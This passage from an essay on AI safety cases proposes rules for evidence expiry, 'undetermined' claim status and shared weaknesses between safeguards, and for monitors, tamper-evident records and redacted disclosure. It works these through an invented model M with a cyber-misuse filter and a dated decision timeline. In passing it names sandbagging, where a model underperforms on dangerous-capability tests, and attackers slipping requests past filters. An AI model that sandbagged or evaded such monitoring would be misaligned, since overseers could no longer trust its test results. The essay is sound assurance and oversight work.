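This would save a lot of retesting, but somebody has to judge the size of each change, and a short round of fine-tuning can greatly alter a model's behavior. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) has a stricter rule. Each component has a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, and evidence counts only if the fingerprints match those of the system awaiting release. Any exception, such as ignoring formatting changes, must be in a written policy that people can review. M's developer should probably use the strict rule for the model and the filter, and Srivastava's table for everything else.

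Every item also needs a date, an expiry rule and an owner, because developers keep trying to make their models more capable. DeepMind's argument depended partly on Gemini's poor awareness of its own situation, but better awareness makes a product more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

An item with no expiry rule should count as expired. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) finds this default in DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which a change invalidates earlier approval unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* starts from a similar assumption, that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. In the SACM 2.4 draft, by contrast, an element without a validity period can count as always valid.

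The owner receives the reminder and arranges the retest. Srivastava adds the useful safeguard that permission to operate a system cannot outlast the evidence it depends on.

### When evidence runs out or fails together

Developers learn what a frontier model can do mainly by testing it, so a claim should become "undetermined" when the test supporting it lapses. Srivastava calls this status "Unresolved" and does not allow a developer to treat it as safe.

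A claim is also undetermined when the test is too small to support it. Under Srivastava's rule, a claim about a rate has support only if the upper end of the confidence interval is within the limit. For M's filter, 4 misses in 1,000 requests give a 95% upper bound of 0.91%, which is just within the limit. With 5 misses, the bound is 1.05% and the claim becomes undetermined. Chance alone would produce at least 5 misses in more than a third of weeks. If the developer doubled the audit to 2,000 requests, chance would make the claim undetermined in only about 6% of weeks.

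Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from similar tests, so one flaw can undermine many results. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on every test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Lessons from External Review* reports that DeepMind's case did not rule this out, and that its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in the physical world, cautions against pooling evidence without considering common causes of failure.

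Srivastava's arithmetic shows how much dependence between safeguards can matter. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, both fail together 2% of the time if they are independent. If they are not, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. A notation therefore needs a way to list what evidence items share, such as a testing method or a team of reviewers. When somebody finds a flaw in the shared element, all the items that rely on it should lose force together.

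### Monitors, actions and deadlines

Attackers adapt, and newer models are harder to monitor, so the claim that a monitor would detect a failure needs fresh evidence even if nobody changes the monitor. Srivastava grades safeguards on four levels, which would suit monitors too:

1. The safeguard exists.
2. Somebody has reviewed its design.
3. Tests show that it meets limits set in advance.
4. An independent party has verified those tests.

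A team that tests its own safeguard cannot get past the third level.

A developer can change a service for millions of people in minutes, but fixing a model doesn't undo harm that people have already done with it. Each failed claim should therefore lead to an action and a deadline that the developer chose beforehand. Srivastava's options are to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, repair or stop. When severe harm is possible and a relevant claim has failed or is unresolved, a restriction has to include a tested safeguard, outside the model, that blocks the route to that harm. Limiting M to 10% of its customers would not qualify, because the attackers might be among them.

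This is a sensible rule, but Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions. Its worked example is an invented customer-refund system.

### What outsiders can see and trust

Some of M's evidence would be dangerous to publish, since attackers could use the test tasks and the requests that got past the filter. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that developers at least disclose that such evidence exists, explain its role and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. It finds that such customers would also benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but that frontier developers do not currently provide one.

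A redacted view could show each claim's status, the date it last changed and the next deadline. Even this could help attackers by revealing when M's filter had failed. The developer could show regulators every change immediately and delay the public version until it had repaired the filter or restricted access.

Outsiders also need to know that nobody has rewritten the safety case's history. A frontier developer usually writes and stores its own safety case, often with help from AI tools, and Barrett and colleagues identify attacks on the assurance infrastructure itself as a possible route to harm. If each new entry includes the fingerprint of the previous one, altering an old entry breaks the chain and can be detected. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* also requires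 a valid digital signature on each piece of evidence. These measures reveal later changes, but they can't show that an entry was true when it was written.

### Which notation meets which requirement

In this table, "extension" means that the developer would have to add its own fields or use a separate tool.

| Requirement | GSN | SACM 2.3 | SACM 2.4 beta | What no notation can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
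| Exact system tested | Extension | Partly | Partly | A way to predict which changes matter |
| Date, expiry and owner | Extension | No expiry date | Expiry is optional | A well-founded lifetime |
| "Undetermined" status | Extension | Partly, as "needsSupport" | Yes | – |
| Shared weaknesses | Links, updated by hand | Links, updated by hand | Optional | Knowledge of weaknesses that nobody has found |
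| Claim about the monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proof that it would catch an unfamiliar failure |
| Action and deadline | Extension | Extension | Extension | – |
| Redacted view with status | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| Tamper-evident history | Extension | Extension | Extension | – |

The last column matters most because better software could supply everything else in the table, but even a perfect notation would not show whether M performed to its full ability on the attack tasks. The DeepMind reviewers doubt that behavioural tests alone can ever be enough for a decision with such high stakes.

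### Model M as one record

This record combines all the requirements for M. The new details, such as the owners and deadlines, are invented, like the rest of the example.

```
SYSTEM   M 1.0, coding tools, filter F1, online access only

CLAIMS
G0   M's cyber-misuse risk is acceptably low
     needs GA, GB, GM, GC1, GC2
GA   M solves at most 10% of the hard attack tasks     needs EA
GB   The filter misses at most 1% of prohibited
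     requests, judged on the latest weekly audit       needs EB
GM   The audit would reveal a failing filter           needs EM
GC1  M's weights are not public                        needs EC1
GC2  Customers cannot fine-tune M, and no
     fine-tuned version exists                         needs EC2
GA, GB and GM hold only while GC1 and GC2 hold

EVIDENCE                 MADE       LASTS     OWNER      RELIES ON
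EA   Attack-task test    1 March    180 days  Testing    K1
EB   Filter audit        Weekly     10 days   Filter     Reviewers
EM   Planted requests    Monthly    40 days   Red team   K1, reviewers
EC1  Search for copies   Daily      2 days    Security   -
EC2  Fine-tuning check   Hourly     3 hours   Product    -
K1 is the red team's catalogue of attack methods

STATUS RULES
Evidence expires, or what it relies on is flawed: claim undetermined
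A condition fails: claims that depend on it undetermined
G0 takes the worst status among the claims it needs
Software can lower a status, but a named person restores it

If GA is undetermined, M gets no new tools or wider access and is suspended after 30 days. If GB or GM is undetermined, M accepts cyber requests only from verified customers and is suspended after 30 days. If GB is defeated, the same restriction applies, but M is suspended after 7 days. If GA or GC2 is defeated, M is suspended immediately. If GC1 is defeated, M is suspended immediately, likely targets are warned, and nobody can restore GC1.

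HISTORY  Each entry is signed and holds the last entry's fingerprint.
         The regulator receives the latest fingerprint every week.
```

The next table follows M from its release on 6 March 2026, which was also the day of the first audit. S means supported, U undetermined and D defeated. A D for G0 means the argument has failed, although the risk may still be low.

| Date | Event | GA | GB | GM | GC1 | GC2 | G0 | Decision |
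|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Release, with 4 misses in the first audit | S | S | S | S | S | S | Offer M until 28 August, when EA expires |
| 24 July | The 21st audit finds 18 misses | S | D | S | S | S | D | Limit cyber requests to verified customers, and repair the filter by 31 July |
| 29 July | The repaired filter, F2, has 3 misses in a fresh audit | S | S | S | S | S | S | Lift the restriction |
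| 29 August | The attack-task test has expired | U | S | S | S | S | U | Allow no new tools or wider access, and finish the retest by 28 September |
| 18 September | M solves 7% of the tasks in the retest | S | S | S | S | S | S | Offer M until 17 March 2027 |
| 2 November | Customers gain access to fine-tuning | U | U | U | S | D | D | Suspend M |
| 5 November | Fine-tuning is closed, and a person confirms that every fine-tuned version is gone | S | S | S | S | S | S | Resume the service, and search the logs for misuse since 2 November |
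| 1 December | Researchers publish a new way to disguise attack requests and get better answers to them | U | S | U | S | S | U | Allow no new tools or wider access, limit cyber requests to verified customers, and repeat both tests by 31 December |

The decision on 29 August is defensible because the filter is still a tested safeguard outside the model. If the test had instead expired between 24 and 29 July, when the filter was failing, M's safety would have depended mainly on the identity check for verified customers. The developer therefore needs evidence that the check works before having to rely on it.

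The December event shows why the record lists what each evidence item relies on. The testers and the red team both used catalogue K1, which lacks the new technique, so GA and GM lose their support on the same day, although the retest's dates alone would keep it valid until March 2027. The audit still shows an acceptable miss rate, but nobody knows whether that rate would include requests disguised in the new way. Anyone with the redacted view would see only that G0 had been undetermined since 1 December and that a decision was due by 31 December.

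Feakins and colleagues would find the record incomplete because it starts when M goes on sale. They would expect it to cover M's training too, including any steps the developer took to limit what M learned about cyberattacks. If M solved 13% of the tasks in the December retest, the record's rules would require the developer to suspend M, but the record contains nothing about how to train a safer version.
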